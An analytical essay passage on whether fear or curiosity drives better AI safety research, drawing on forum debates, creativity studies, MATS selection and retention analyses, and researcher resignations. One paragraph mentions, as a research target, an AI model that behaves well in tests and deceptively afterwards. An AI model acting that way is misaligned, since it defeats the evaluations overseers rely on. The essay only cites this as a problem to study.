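Experienced researchers who complain about deference rarely mention fear. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about the field's strategy and mistakes. Four thought that many people in the field don't think enough for themselves, and eight called it too insular. Alex Turner objected to "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers. Daniel Filan said that newcomers look for the most official or approved way to get involved, which sounds more like ambition than fear. The interviewees were not a representative sample. The interviewer also did not ask all of them about deference, so the numbers are minimums.

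The rush into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its answers, suggests that interest doesn't protect people from following a crowd. The question drew in the mathematics student and is probably the most attractive puzzle in the field. Yet Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Researchers who study language processing complain that the newcomers rediscover existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics, gave some less flattering reasons for the topic's popularity, including students' need for advisers, funders' need for people to fund, and free pizza.

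A topic may be popular because it is good. Nanda had several offers and chose interpretability because it excited him. He credits his mentor's way of thinking with making him a far better researcher. A student absorbed in the work can learn from a mentor's outlook and later outgrow it, but she may never ask whether the topic helps make AI safer, since she enjoys it either way.

Deferring to other researchers also requires knowing what they think. In the survey by Berg and colleagues, alignment researchers guessed accurately which kinds of research their colleagues found promising, but they wrongly expected the community to see safety research and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible. A newcomer who adopted this supposed consensus would have copied a minority view.

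A satirical dialogue on one of the forums portrays an extreme case of deference. A newcomer hears that superintelligent AI could bring enormous abundance and, after a long struggle, becomes an AI researcher. He then hears that he should have gone into safety, so he switches at great personal sacrifice. Next he hears that he picked the wrong kind of safety problem and switches again, but the new problem is now the wrong kind too. One reader thought his wish for the community's approval overrode his other motives. He starts out enthusiastic, and nothing in the dialogue suggests that he is ever afraid.

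Another forum participant said, from experience, that people who find AI safety both important and interesting, and who can withstand social pressure, have done very well in alignment research. The participant worried about people who find it important but lack the curiosity or the resilience. This is one person's impression, though it fits Hyvärinen's story, in which she had plenty of skill and kept her doubts to herself for years. A fellowship could look for this resilience by asking applicants to name a researcher they admire and explain where that person is wrong. A frightened applicant who reads critically might answer better than a cheerful one who mainly wants to be liked.

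## Whether fear harms research judgment

A researcher who thinks for herself can still pick a poor problem or stay too long with a failing approach. Critics of fear-based recruiting expect frightened people to make these mistakes more often. They argue that such people know what they want to get away from, but that this doesn't help them decide what to work on.

### Running away and running towards

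Richard Ngo opens his series on replacing fear with a geometric version of this idea. He asks readers to picture one point they want to get away from and another they want to reach. If they can move only along one line, they would move the same way for either reason. A pupil who must pass mathematics to finish school will open the textbook whether she dreads failing or looks forward to graduating. But most choices allow movement in many directions, and someone who only wants to get away can end up almost anywhere. Ngo thinks this is how people come to spend years on degrees they don't want.

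The guidance disappears quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the direction in which someone flees is unrelated to the direction of the goal. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Ignoring the sign, the average overlap between two random directions is 1 on a line, 0.64 on a plane, 0.26 in ten dimensions and about 0.08 in a hundred. Someone who travelled 100 km in a random direction through a hundred-dimensional space would on average cover only about 8 km along the line to the goal, and half the time she would be moving away from it.

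A dimension here is any independent way research projects can differ, such as the failure they address, the models they use or how soon anyone could apply the result. AI safety projects differ in many such ways, so if the assumption of randomness held, a frightened researcher would do little better than one who picked projects at random.

The assumption is the weak part of the argument. If the direction of flight leaned even slightly towards the goal, with an overlap of 0.3, the traveller would gain 30 km in every 100, however many dimensions there were. Ngo accepts that the two directions may be related, but thinks the connection is unreliable. That seems right for his own examples. A good marriage is much more than the absence of loneliness, so fear of being alone is a poor guide to finding one. But a safety researcher's goal may be exactly the absence of what she fears.

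Much then depends on how specific the fear is. An engineer who fears that a model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards already has part of a research plan. She needs a model that can do this, a test it can't distinguish from real use, and an independent way to check whether its behaviour was deceptive. The biology student who fears that AI will somehow kill everyone has no such plan, because he could describe almost any project as a way to prevent that. Ngo's argument applies much better to him than to her. A mentor could help him more by asking exactly what he fears than by telling him to be less afraid.

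Even a specific fear can lead a researcher to the wrong problem if the feared failure is vivid but unlikely. The engineer might spend five years on deceptive models while a duller fault, such as a bank's software misreading a common instruction, does the harm. Her work would address the failure she feared, but she would have misjudged how likely it was, a mistake that a calm person could also make.

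The geometric argument is stronger against fear of failure or of other people. A fellow who dreads looking stupid will move away from questions he might fail to answer and towards work that reviewers will accept, and neither direction has much to do with reducing risk. The forum critics' claim that frightened researchers explain away a snag also fits this fear best, because a researcher who dreads failing has a strong reason to avoid finding out that her method doesn't work, whereas dread of a catastrophe would give her a strong reason to find out. The two fears can combine, though, and a person who thinks lives depend on his project may be the least able to admit that it has failed.

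Ngo has since gone further and argued that organisations devoted to a cause often bring about its opposite, which he calls "pessimization" and considers especially common among activists. On the geometric picture, activists' fear would lead them towards the danger more often than chance would. Another forum writer replies in *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* that ordinary failures explain most of the cases and that people learn more by examining the cause of each one. This second view seems safer until somebody counts how many campaigns backfired and how many achieved nothing.

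### Thinking without a purpose

Fear could also harm research before anyone chooses a project, by cutting off the idle thoughts that new ideas come from. Tsvi (2023), in *Please don't throw your mind away*, makes this case through an imagined conversation with a newcomer to the field who is learning machine learning because people say human-level AI may be close. Asked what has seemed fun lately, the newcomer shows Tsvi a video of an octopus making a strange swirling movement and suggests that it may be a mating dance or a way to scare off predators. Tsvi is worried to learn that the newcomer loves animal behaviour but has stopped thinking about it to make time for machine learning.

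He doesn't object to "urgent real thinking", his term for working backwards from a desired result to the steps that would achieve it. But he thinks urgency often produces a fake version, in which people repeat answers from a blog post without noticing contradictions or making predictions of their own. Even the real version tends to crowd out what he calls playful thinking, which people do only because something has caught their attention.

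Tsvi gives many reasons why researchers need play. People's sense of what is interesting draws on knowledge they can't put into words, which they lose if they think only about things they can justify. Play also gives them practice in setting up questions. Someone working through a reading list never has to decide what is worth asking, a skill researchers badly need in a young field without agreed methods. And a person who follows her own interests will spend time on things nobody else is considering. Tsvi himself stares at a mathematical object until it looks unfamiliar, then alters it or turns it upside down, and he finds the idea easier to use elsewhere afterwards.

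Tsvi argues that people who keep interrupting their own play eventually stop playing, much as a toddler would stop building if someone knocked over every tower. At the end of the conversation, the newcomer resolves to have more fun with mathematics because it will help with learning. Tsvi groans, since fun that needs to be justified by its effect on human survival is still work. A fellowship that took his advice would have to give its fellows free time without asking what came of it.

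The essay is about urgency, not dread. Readers who recognised themselves in it described the harm more precisely. One decided to devote their life to alignment after learning about GPT-3, then spent about six months working on whatever was fun. They attribute most of their usefulness as a researcher to that work. They then spent two years on mostly dutiful work, which they think eroded their productivity and their thinking. They believed in the cause throughout, so the belief alone can't explain the decline.

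Another reader blamed the habit of immediately checking every new idea against the goal. Most ideas fail the check, and researchers trim the few that pass until they sound useful. A third pointed out that even very good ideas look unpromising at first, so someone who asks within seconds whether an idea will have any impact nearly always answers "probably not" and never explores related ideas.

An invented example shows when the habit does harm. Suppose 2 of every 100 ideas are valuable, and 30% of valuable ideas look promising at first, compared with 10% of worthless ones. A researcher who pursues only the promising ideas will pursue about ten, of which about 6% are valuable, compared with 2% if she had chosen at random. She is right to filter if she has time for only ten ideas, but if she has time for all 100, filtering makes her miss 70% of the valuable ones. So someone who correctly believes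 that time is short may be showing good judgment when she cuts off her curiosity, and Tsvi's warning is more useful to people who have more time than they feel they have.

Two commenters doubted that play looks like Tsvi's examples, which come mostly from mathematics and physics. One said it was convenient that the recommended fun was so prestigious, when most people, including very able ones, would rather dance, draw or play sport. The other recalled riding bikes as a child without ever wondering how the gears worked, and learning to enjoy intellectual puzzles as a teenager from books that presented this as what clever people do. Such a person may be deferring to others even when they play.

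Tsvi replied that he had meant playful thinking, which is narrower than fun. He would consider it sane to turn down a two-year surfing holiday because alignment was too urgent. But if someone stopped thinking about things they were deeply curious about because they couldn't see how it helped alignment, he would want to know who had told them to stop. He also agreed with a reader who said that urgent thinking suits some people, and hoped those people could think that way in peace if others felt less pressure to copy them.

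Another reader compared the question to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, in which people try many things while they know little and focus once they have learned enough. On that view, newcomers have the most to gain from play, but they are also the most likely to be cramming. None of these commenters measured anything, and people who felt that play had hurt them had less reason to comment.

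### Attractive problems and easy ones

Curiosity may be a poor guide too. The mathematics student could spend ten years on beautiful questions whose answers would make no one safer. Critics have long suspected that the field has a similar problem, although their best-known complaint is that researchers choose questions more because they are easy than because they are beautiful.

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, though he lost them in the park. His explanation begins with two imaginary graduates. Alice spends several months on how to extract the knowledge stored in a model, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob spends as long on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge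 the answer. He produces some toy results, feels he is making progress, and gets more funding. Alice showed better judgment by stopping, but Bob is the one who stays in the field. If the same thing happens to hundreds of people, most researchers will end up on problems that produce quick results, whether or not those problems matter.

Wentworth thinks individuals also flinch. A third character, Carol, glimpses the hard part of the problem Alice worked on, sees nowhere to begin, and turns back to something easier within seconds. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for instance by saying that the easier version will help a little or that future AI systems can do the rest. He believes that people with enough technical background don't flinch, because they can see a way to start. He thinks this takes roughly the background of a postdoctoral physicist, and blames recruitment through effective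 altruism's student clubs for bringing in people with less.

Carol's flinch comes from fear of being stuck rather than fear of AI. Dread of a catastrophe could make her return to the hard part, because she knows an easy result won't save anyone. It could also make being stuck so painful that she flinches sooner. Curiosity could work either way too, since some people love a problem because it is hard, but problems that give quick feedback are usually more fun. Wentworth's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer either kind of recruit, though the people he admires, mostly theorists who gathered at the ILIAD conference, don't sound like they joined out of panic.

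His critics answered that he had mistaken good sense for cowardice. In a later review, one wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of problems that people can solve. The reviewer also thought he was wrong about fellows' technical backgrounds and was mainly complaining that other researchers' tastes differed from his. Another researcher had pointed out that most work in many fields is poor. Even one of ILIAD's organisers felt ambivalent about his praise and defended several of the research programmes he dismissed.

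The disagreement between Wentworth and his reviewer looks smaller with invented numbers. Suppose solving the core problem is worth 100 units and solving an easier one is worth 1. A graduate with a 0.1% chance at the core problem and a 60% chance at the easier one should take the easier one, for an expected 0.6 units instead of 0.1. A specialist with a 5% chance at the core problem should work on that, for an expected 5 units. Wentworth and his reviewer could both accept this calculation. They differ over how much the easier problems are worth, and Wentworth acknowledges that his essay doesn't argue that point.

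A more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but disliked its assumption that a researcher must face the big problem directly. The reviewer thought people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do excellent alignment work without trying to solve the problem at all, because the field also needs deep scientific understanding. A curious beginner has not yet developed that taste, so this defence applies better to experienced researchers than to new recruits.

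Interpretability is the obvious test case because so many people find it fascinating. Dan Hendrycks has called the rush into it misguided, as the last section described. One participant in the forum debate was gentler, and thought that about 90% of the work was worthless but that the topic could plausibly lead to the core problems if there were ten times as much time as seems to remain. On this view, the value of following curiosity depends on how much time is left.

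Later events partly support the critics. In March 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into pieces people can understand, did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and the team gave the tool lower priority. In December 2025 it announced a broader move from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems that bear directly on safety and tasks that would show whether a method helped. Nanda was excited about the topic but still changed course when the results disappointed. A frightened researcher might have asked sooner whether the tool was useful, or might never have spent the years needed to build it.

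### Scientists' motives and their output

Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, studied how motives relate to output among scientists outside AI safety. They used two rounds of a US National Science Foundation survey, with a sample of 1,707 people with doctorates who worked full time in research, development or design at private companies. Respondents rated the importance of seven features of a job on a four-point scale, and Sauermann and Cohen compared the ratings with how many US patents each person had applied for.

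People who cared more about intellectual challenge, independence or money tended to apply for more patents, especially those who cared about challenge. People who cared more about job security or responsibility tended to apply for fewer. Longer hours also went with more patents, but didn't explain the differences between people with different motives. Sauermann and Cohen concluded that motives affect what people do with their hours more than how many hours they work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Motivated to innovate* describes an earlier version of the study, with a sample of more than 11,000. In that version, people who rated challenge as very important worked longer and filed more applications per hour.

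Sauermann suggested to R&D World, in *Want Innovation?*, that people who want a challenge may choose more promising projects or be more curious, while those who want security may choose safer projects. The paper cites psychological research suggesting that people who want to avoid threats may consider fewer solutions. If fear of AI has the same effect, frightened researchers may overlook unusual solutions.

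Job security is the only motive in the survey that resembles avoidance, and it is very different from dread of extinction. A safety researcher who quits a permanent job because she thinks time is short has shown that she cares little about job security, so on this measure she resembles the productive group. The result for money also counts against the view that only love of the work produces good research. The average rating for challenge was 3.75 out of 4, so the study mostly compared scientists who called challenge very important with those who called it somewhat important, not curious scientists with incurious ones.

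Patents are also a poor measure of judgment. Alice would have no patents from the months she spent finding out that her approach didn't work, although that may have been the most sensible decision in Wentworth's story. An inventor could file ten applications on an idea that someone with better judgment would have dropped.

Time pressure is closer to what urgent researchers experience. In 2002, Teresa Amabile and colleagues at Harvard Business School published a study of more than 9,000 diary entries by 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven US companies. On the days of greatest pressure, people were 45% less likely to think creatively than on other days, and the drop lasted into the next two days. Some people did think creatively under extreme pressure, usually when they could concentrate on one problem and believed that the deadline was real. Amabile and her colleagues compared this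 to being on a mission. Defenders of urgency can fairly cite that exception, but it applied to people with a clear task and few interruptions, and a fellow who reads alarming news between meetings has neither. The study was also observational, and the pressure it recorded came from project deadlines.

In 2008 Matthijs Baas and colleagues combined 102 effect sizes from 25 years of research on mood and creativity. Good moods went with slightly more creativity than neutral ones, with a correlation of 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. Bad moods as a whole made no reliable difference. Sadness didn't go with lower creativity, but fear and anxiety did, mainly because frightened people moved less freely between different kinds of idea.

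Laboratory experiments on fear and creativity are the most direct support for the critics, because they concern fear itself. Yet a typical creativity test asks people to spend a few minutes thinking of unusual uses for a brick, while a research project lasts months and includes many days when the researcher isn't especially afraid. Creativity is also only part of judgment. Someone checking another team's safety test for errors may need suspicion more than creativity, and no one in these experiments had to decide whether to abandon a project.

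### What the MATS applications show

The largest dataset on how the field judges newcomers comes from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. Applicants ranked several AI risks, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS wanted to find out whether people were working on AI safety for the right reasons.

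MATS (2026) examined its selection process in 31 linked, unsigned analyses, published in May on a website separate from the fellowship's own. Whoever wrote them had access to MATS's application records, mentors' ratings and alumni survey, and was trying to improve selection for the autumn. The analyses are best read as internal working papers, without the outside checks a journal article would get.

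The main result, from MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, is that applicants who agreed more closely with the reference ranking of risks were more likely to be listed by at least one stream (a mentor or group of mentors). After the early rounds, streams listed the applicants they wanted in order of preference.

| Applicants by agreement score | Average score | Share on a mentor's list |
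|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

The agreement score had an AUC of 0.646, which means a randomly chosen listed applicant would score higher than a randomly chosen unlisted one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the score were useless. The relationship is real but weak. Even among the highest-scoring fifth of applicants, about 85% appeared on no list.

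Much of it arose before the mentors chose anyone, because applicants with low scores were less likely to get through the early rounds. Among the 791 people who reached the last stage on the empirical track, the AUC fell to 0.612. A companion analysis, *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, tested whether the score added anything to MATS's main score for research, technical and interpersonal skills. Using both raised the AUC by 0.028, but the margin of error ran from slightly below zero to 0.062, so there may be no gain.

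The number of AI safety activities that applicants listed, such as courses and programmes, had almost no predictive value (AUC 0.525), so mentors didn't simply favour whoever had spent the most time in the community.

None of this measures fear. An applicant could put extinction at the top of the list because he is afraid of it, because he finds the argument convincing, or because he learned the expected order from forum posts. Someone who had thought hard and reached an unusual order would score lower than someone who had memorised the usual one. The score may therefore reward conformity, and a fellowship that relied on it heavily could worsen the copying of views described earlier. A more innocent explanation is that people who have thought carefully about AI risks tend to reach similar conclusions and also tend to be better researchers.

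Appearing on a mentor's list is also different from doing good research. MATS found that a standard coding test predicted admission well in three cohorts but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the fellows' work. The same could be true of the agreement score, but MATS couldn't check because the summer 2026 cohort had no ratings at the time of the analysis.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application data with mentors' ratings of 55 to 67 fellows in each of three earlier cohorts. Together, the application features accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in ratings. In two of the cohorts, the features included a reviewer's rating of each applicant's motivation to work on AI safety, but no feature predicted performance strongly and consistently. The study could have missed a modest effect of motivation because the cohorts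 were small and MATS had already turned away the weakest applicants.

Mentors score fellows separately on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that a single overall impression explains 60% to 69% of the variation in their scores. A mentor who likes a fellow's commitment may rate her experiments more generously, or may assume that a good experimenter is committed. If MATS reported that dedicated fellows did better research, part of the finding could come from mentors letting one rating influence another.

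A more promising tool, already in use, is a test of research taste, the sense of which questions and methods are worth pursuing. About 400 late-stage applicants took it, and according to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, it predicted mentors' choices about as well as the skills score did. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, so the test seems to measure something other than technical ability. Nobody yet knows whether people who do well on it go on to choose better projects. MATS could try out the questions about dread and interest that a long-term study of recruits would need, and compare the answers with the test scores.

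## What retention data show

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and a forum writer who studied nine fellowships found a similar share. Neither source separates alumni by motive, so the figures don't show whether fear-motivated fellows stay in the field longer than curiosity-driven ones. Fear-motivated fellows should leave sooner if dread wears researchers out, and stay longer if urgency keeps people at work. If half of all fellows were fear-motivated, an overall rate of 80% could mean that 70% of the fear-motivated fellows and 90% of the others stayed, or the reverse.

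### What the fellowships count

MATS publishes its retention figure in its calls for applications. In the call for its ninth programme, the figure was 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025, and MATS added that 10% had co-founded safety or security start-ups that were still active. In the call for summer 2026, about half a year later, the figure was about 80% of alumni, with no cut-off for graduation date.

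The cut-off matters because people who have just finished a fellowship have had little time to leave. According to a forum commenter who collected MATS's published figures, about three quarters of its fellows now continue into an extension of six to twelve months. They are working in AI safety during the extension, but nobody knows yet whether they will find jobs when their funding ends.

Even with a cut-off, 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how long ago people graduated. If the same proportion of remaining alumni left every year, 80% retention after one year would leave 11% after ten, while 80% after three years would leave 48% after ten. In practice people probably leave fastest at the start, so both ten-year figures may be too low. MATS had trained 446 fellows over four years and now takes about 120 at a time, so many of its alumni finished recently.

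The broadest dataset covers 647 people from nine fellowships, a third of them from MATS. Its creator reviewed their profiles by hand, using AI tools to help extract the details, and included people still on a programme, who can't have left yet. If there were 100 of them (an invented figure) and the creator counted them all as staying, an overall rate of 80% would mean that 76% of those who had finished had stayed.

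One reader, surprised by the high share, asked how the creator had defined working in AI safety. The creator had judged by eye, without a formal definition, and called the results a rough indication. Many jobs are hard to classify, such as a doctorate on how neural networks store facts or a security job at a cloud provider. If 75 of 100 alumni clearly worked in the field, 15 clearly didn't and 10 had jobs like these, one careful person could report 75% and another 85%, a difference as large as the effect many people would expect fear to have.

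In the same dataset, 139 people (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship. Of these, 80 had done another beforehand and 72 did another afterwards, with a few in both groups. Only 15 of 218 MATS fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 17 of 84 ERA fellows. The dataset's creator took this as a sign that ERA works more as a stepping stone.

A second fellowship is ambiguous evidence of commitment. One reader pointed out that changing careers may take some people three months and others six, so a second placement may simply be part of the move. It may also mean that someone looked for a permanent job and didn't find one. A retention figure counts both people as staying, although the one who couldn't find a job may be close to giving up.

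### Alumni who don't reply

Fellowships also survey their alumni, but these surveys miss the people who don't reply. Suppose a fellowship has 500 alumni, 230 of them (46%) reply, and 179 of those (78%) still work in the field. Based on the replies alone, true retention could be anywhere from 36% (179 out of 500), if none of the others stayed, to 90% (449 out of 500), if all of them did.

People who have left the field have less reason to open an email from their old fellowship, so retention among the 270 who didn't reply is probably below 78%. If 40% of them had stayed, overall retention would be 57%, about 20 points lower than the rate among those who replied.

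The organisers could narrow the range with fairly little effort by picking 50 of the 270 non-respondents at random and contacting them, by phone if necessary, until all 50 had answered. If 20 of the 50 had stayed, the best estimate of overall retention would be 57%, plus or minus about seven points. A reminder email would be easier, but if it persuaded another 100 loyal alumni to reply, 170 people would still be unaccounted for.

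Missing replies would distort a comparison between fear-motivated and curiosity-driven recruits more, because the two groups may have different reasons for not replying. Suppose each group has 200 people and 140 stay, so motive has no effect on retention. In both groups, 84 of those who stayed reply. Of the 60 who left each group, 30 curiosity-driven people reply but only 12 fear-motivated people do, because the rest are ashamed of leaving a cause they thought was vital. The survey would then show 88% retention among the fear-motivated and 74% among the curiosity-driven. Someone who favors recruiting through urgency could cite this 14-point gap as evidence, even though it came entirely from ashamed leavers not replying.

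The nine-fellowship dataset uses public profiles, so it doesn't depend on people replying. But profiles go out of date. Someone who has been unemployed for four months may still list their old job, so people who have left the field may appear to still be in it.

### Why nobody can compare the two groups yet

No retention dataset found so far records why alumni entered the field. Professional profiles list employers and dates, but not motives. MATS could compare its reviewers' ratings of applicants' motivation with where the same fellows work now. But reviewers rate how motivated an applicant seems, so someone driven by fear and someone driven by fascination could both get the top rating.

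Some interviews do record motives, but only among people who haven't got into the field. In one set, 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety described concern about catastrophic risk, a wish to use their skills on something that mattered, and a sense of responsibility strengthened by parenthood or career maturity. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Nobody can know yet how long any of them would stay, and those who give up trying won't appear in retention figures, which cover only people who were accepted.

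This is a large omission, since the summer 2026 MATS cohort had room for only about one in 18 applicants. If fear makes people apply before they are ready, or give up after a third rejection, the effect would show up among the applicants who were not admitted.

A fellowship that did ask about motives would also need many alumni. Telling 80% retention from 70% by the usual statistical standards takes about 290 people in each group. If all 446 MATS fellows had answered and had split evenly between the groups, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more.

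An even split between fear-motivated and other fellows is also unlikely. If only one fellow in five were fear-motivated, distinguishing 80% retention from 70% would take about 880 people in total, more than all nine fellowships in the dataset combined. The organisers would therefore have to pool their records, which would require them all to ask about motive in the same words.

### When there are too few jobs

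People can also leave AI safety because nobody hires them. The forum commenter who collected MATS's figures found one cohort of 18 people that MATS had followed after its extension. Five months later, six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS said the unemployment was partly because there were fewer safety jobs than researchers who wanted them. The figures are second-hand and the group is tiny, but they show that people can stay in the field without secure work.

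Competition for jobs outside research is also intense. Besides the interviews with experienced professionals, there were seven with leaders of organisations and people who match candidates with jobs. One organisation had received 670 applications for one special-projects post. One hiring manager said at least 20 candidates in each round looked qualified straight away. Yet some posts stayed empty for months because employers would rather wait than hire the wrong person. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

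The employers have reasons to be careful about hiring. One found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in trial work, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Others had interviewed applicants who couldn't talk about the experience listed on their CVs. Still, when a good candidate gives up after eight months and returns to an old career, her departure mainly reflects how organisations hire.

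A shortage of jobs can also make a real difference between groups harder to detect. Suppose dread drives some people away, so that 95 of 100 curiosity-driven fellows want to stay in the field but only 80 of 100 fear-motivated ones do. If those 175 people compete for 100 jobs and employers choose among them at random, about 54 of the curiosity-driven fellows and 46 of the fear-motivated ones would get jobs. The gap in retention would be about nine points instead of 15, and detecting it would take many more people.

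Employers' hiring methods could favour one kind of recruit. Five people involved in hiring described questions that test familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events and programmes applicants have attended and whether they know the vocabulary. The biology student who came through a campus club would do well on these. The mathematics student who came straight from her doctorate might not, although she might have stayed for 20 years if hired. Retention would then be higher among fear-motivated recruits because of how they entered the field, whether or not fear made them more likely to stay.

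Someone who accepts insecure work out of fear would count as retained for as long as he kept moving from one short grant to the next. A retention rate doesn't measure how he is doing, so it can't show whether he is committed or failing to look after himself.

### Moves into AI companies

Some alumni do capabilities work, which means improving AI systems rather than making them safer. The creator of the nine-fellowship dataset estimated that about 4.5% of fellows, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. A reader had asked for the number because these companies create the risks that the fellowships exist to reduce. By that reasoning, a fellow who joins a capabilities team is a worse outcome than one who leaves AI altogether, but a simple retention rate would treat them as equal losses. A count based only on employer might even classify the capabilities researcher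 as a success.

A fellow may leave safety research for a job training models because he enjoys the work or because he fears a reckless competitor. Curiosity-driven recruits may make this move more often, since the technical problems are similar and the pay is better. But a frightened recruit who believes that someone will build superintelligence whatever he does may want the most careful company to get there first, and so help it go faster. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the company's staff in much this way. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought they understood the risks well but were locked into a race because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly.

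### Resigning on principle

Sometimes people resign because they take the risks seriously. The best-known recent cases are at Anthropic, and they are hard to classify.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. In his resignation letter, quoted in Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he wrote that he had come to San Francisco after his doctorate "wanting to contribute to AI safety" and had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic. His work there included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He also wrote that people at the company, himself included, constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to write, perhaps take a poetry degree, and return to the UK. The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic* headlined his warning that the "world is in peril", but he blamed several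 interconnected crises, of which AI was only one.

A retention survey would count Sharma as a loss to the field. Asked why he left, he could truthfully say that he had finished what he came to do, that he couldn't live by his values at Anthropic, or that he wanted to write poetry. Landymore complains in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma's resignation letter has almost no specifics. It doesn't show that he joined out of dread or was burned out, and almost any recruit would say they wanted to contribute to AI safety, so his case supports neither side of the argument about fear.

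Coxon is an even stranger case for retention data, because he never worked in safety research. He spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he moved to Anthropic in search of a more cautious company and then left the industry. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, adds that he gave up his equity to go. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. That makes it harder to argue that he was acting for money.

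Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He left because he was worried about what the pressure to win would lead to. A colleague who had the same information but was slightly more hopeful about the future could reasonably have stayed.

A dataset of safety researchers would leave Coxon out, and a count of AI company staff who care about safety would fall by one, but neither would measure the effect of his departure. His announcement drew more than 125 million views. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says that he set off a reaction to worrying developments that had been accumulating, and that within days the leaders of rival companies were agreeing on the need to slow down. Other events had made that response more likely, including a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for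 ways to slow automated AI development. Still, Coxon probably influenced the debate more by leaving than he would have by staying, even though he had not been prominent in the safety community before.

Joe Benton's case shows why it matters whether retention data count people leaving an employer or people leaving the field. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses how safe AI companies' systems are. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the public can't see what happens inside the companies and says he wants to prove that independent checks are possible. A retention measure based on how many people stay on each company's safety team would count his move as a failure, even though he stayed in the field.

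Even people who explain publicly why they left can be misread. In a forum discussion of departures from OpenAI, one participant thought that only one or two safety staff had left any leading company in protest at its safety policies, while another counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former employee then said that distrust of the leadership had been a large part of their decision to leave, but bad safety policies had not. Whether a researcher counted that departure as a protest would depend on how they worded the categories. The 45% of Greenberg's respondents who had considered cutting back or leaving could have had any of these reasons, or could have been tired.

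People who resign publicly are also a small and unusual group. Landymore points out that some resignation letters partly serve to promote the writer's next venture, while other people leave quietly. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, sent colleagues an internal message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm, then left without a public letter. His job history would show only a change of employer.

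The people who stayed are just as informative. Nolan reports that two Anthropic employees publicly backed much of what Coxon had said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its research teams, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, describes many of his former colleagues as "terrified" by the systems they are building. He had reason to stress their fear because he was arguing for more oversight, but he had also worked with them.

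If Marks and Benton are right, many frightened people last in the field, at least at one company. But Marks's observation has several possible explanations. Worried people may stay longer, as defenders of urgency would predict, or they may be promoted more often. Or senior staff may become worried because they see more of what unreleased models can do. Anthropic could find out which of these apply by asking employees how worried they are when they join, every year after that, and when they resign.
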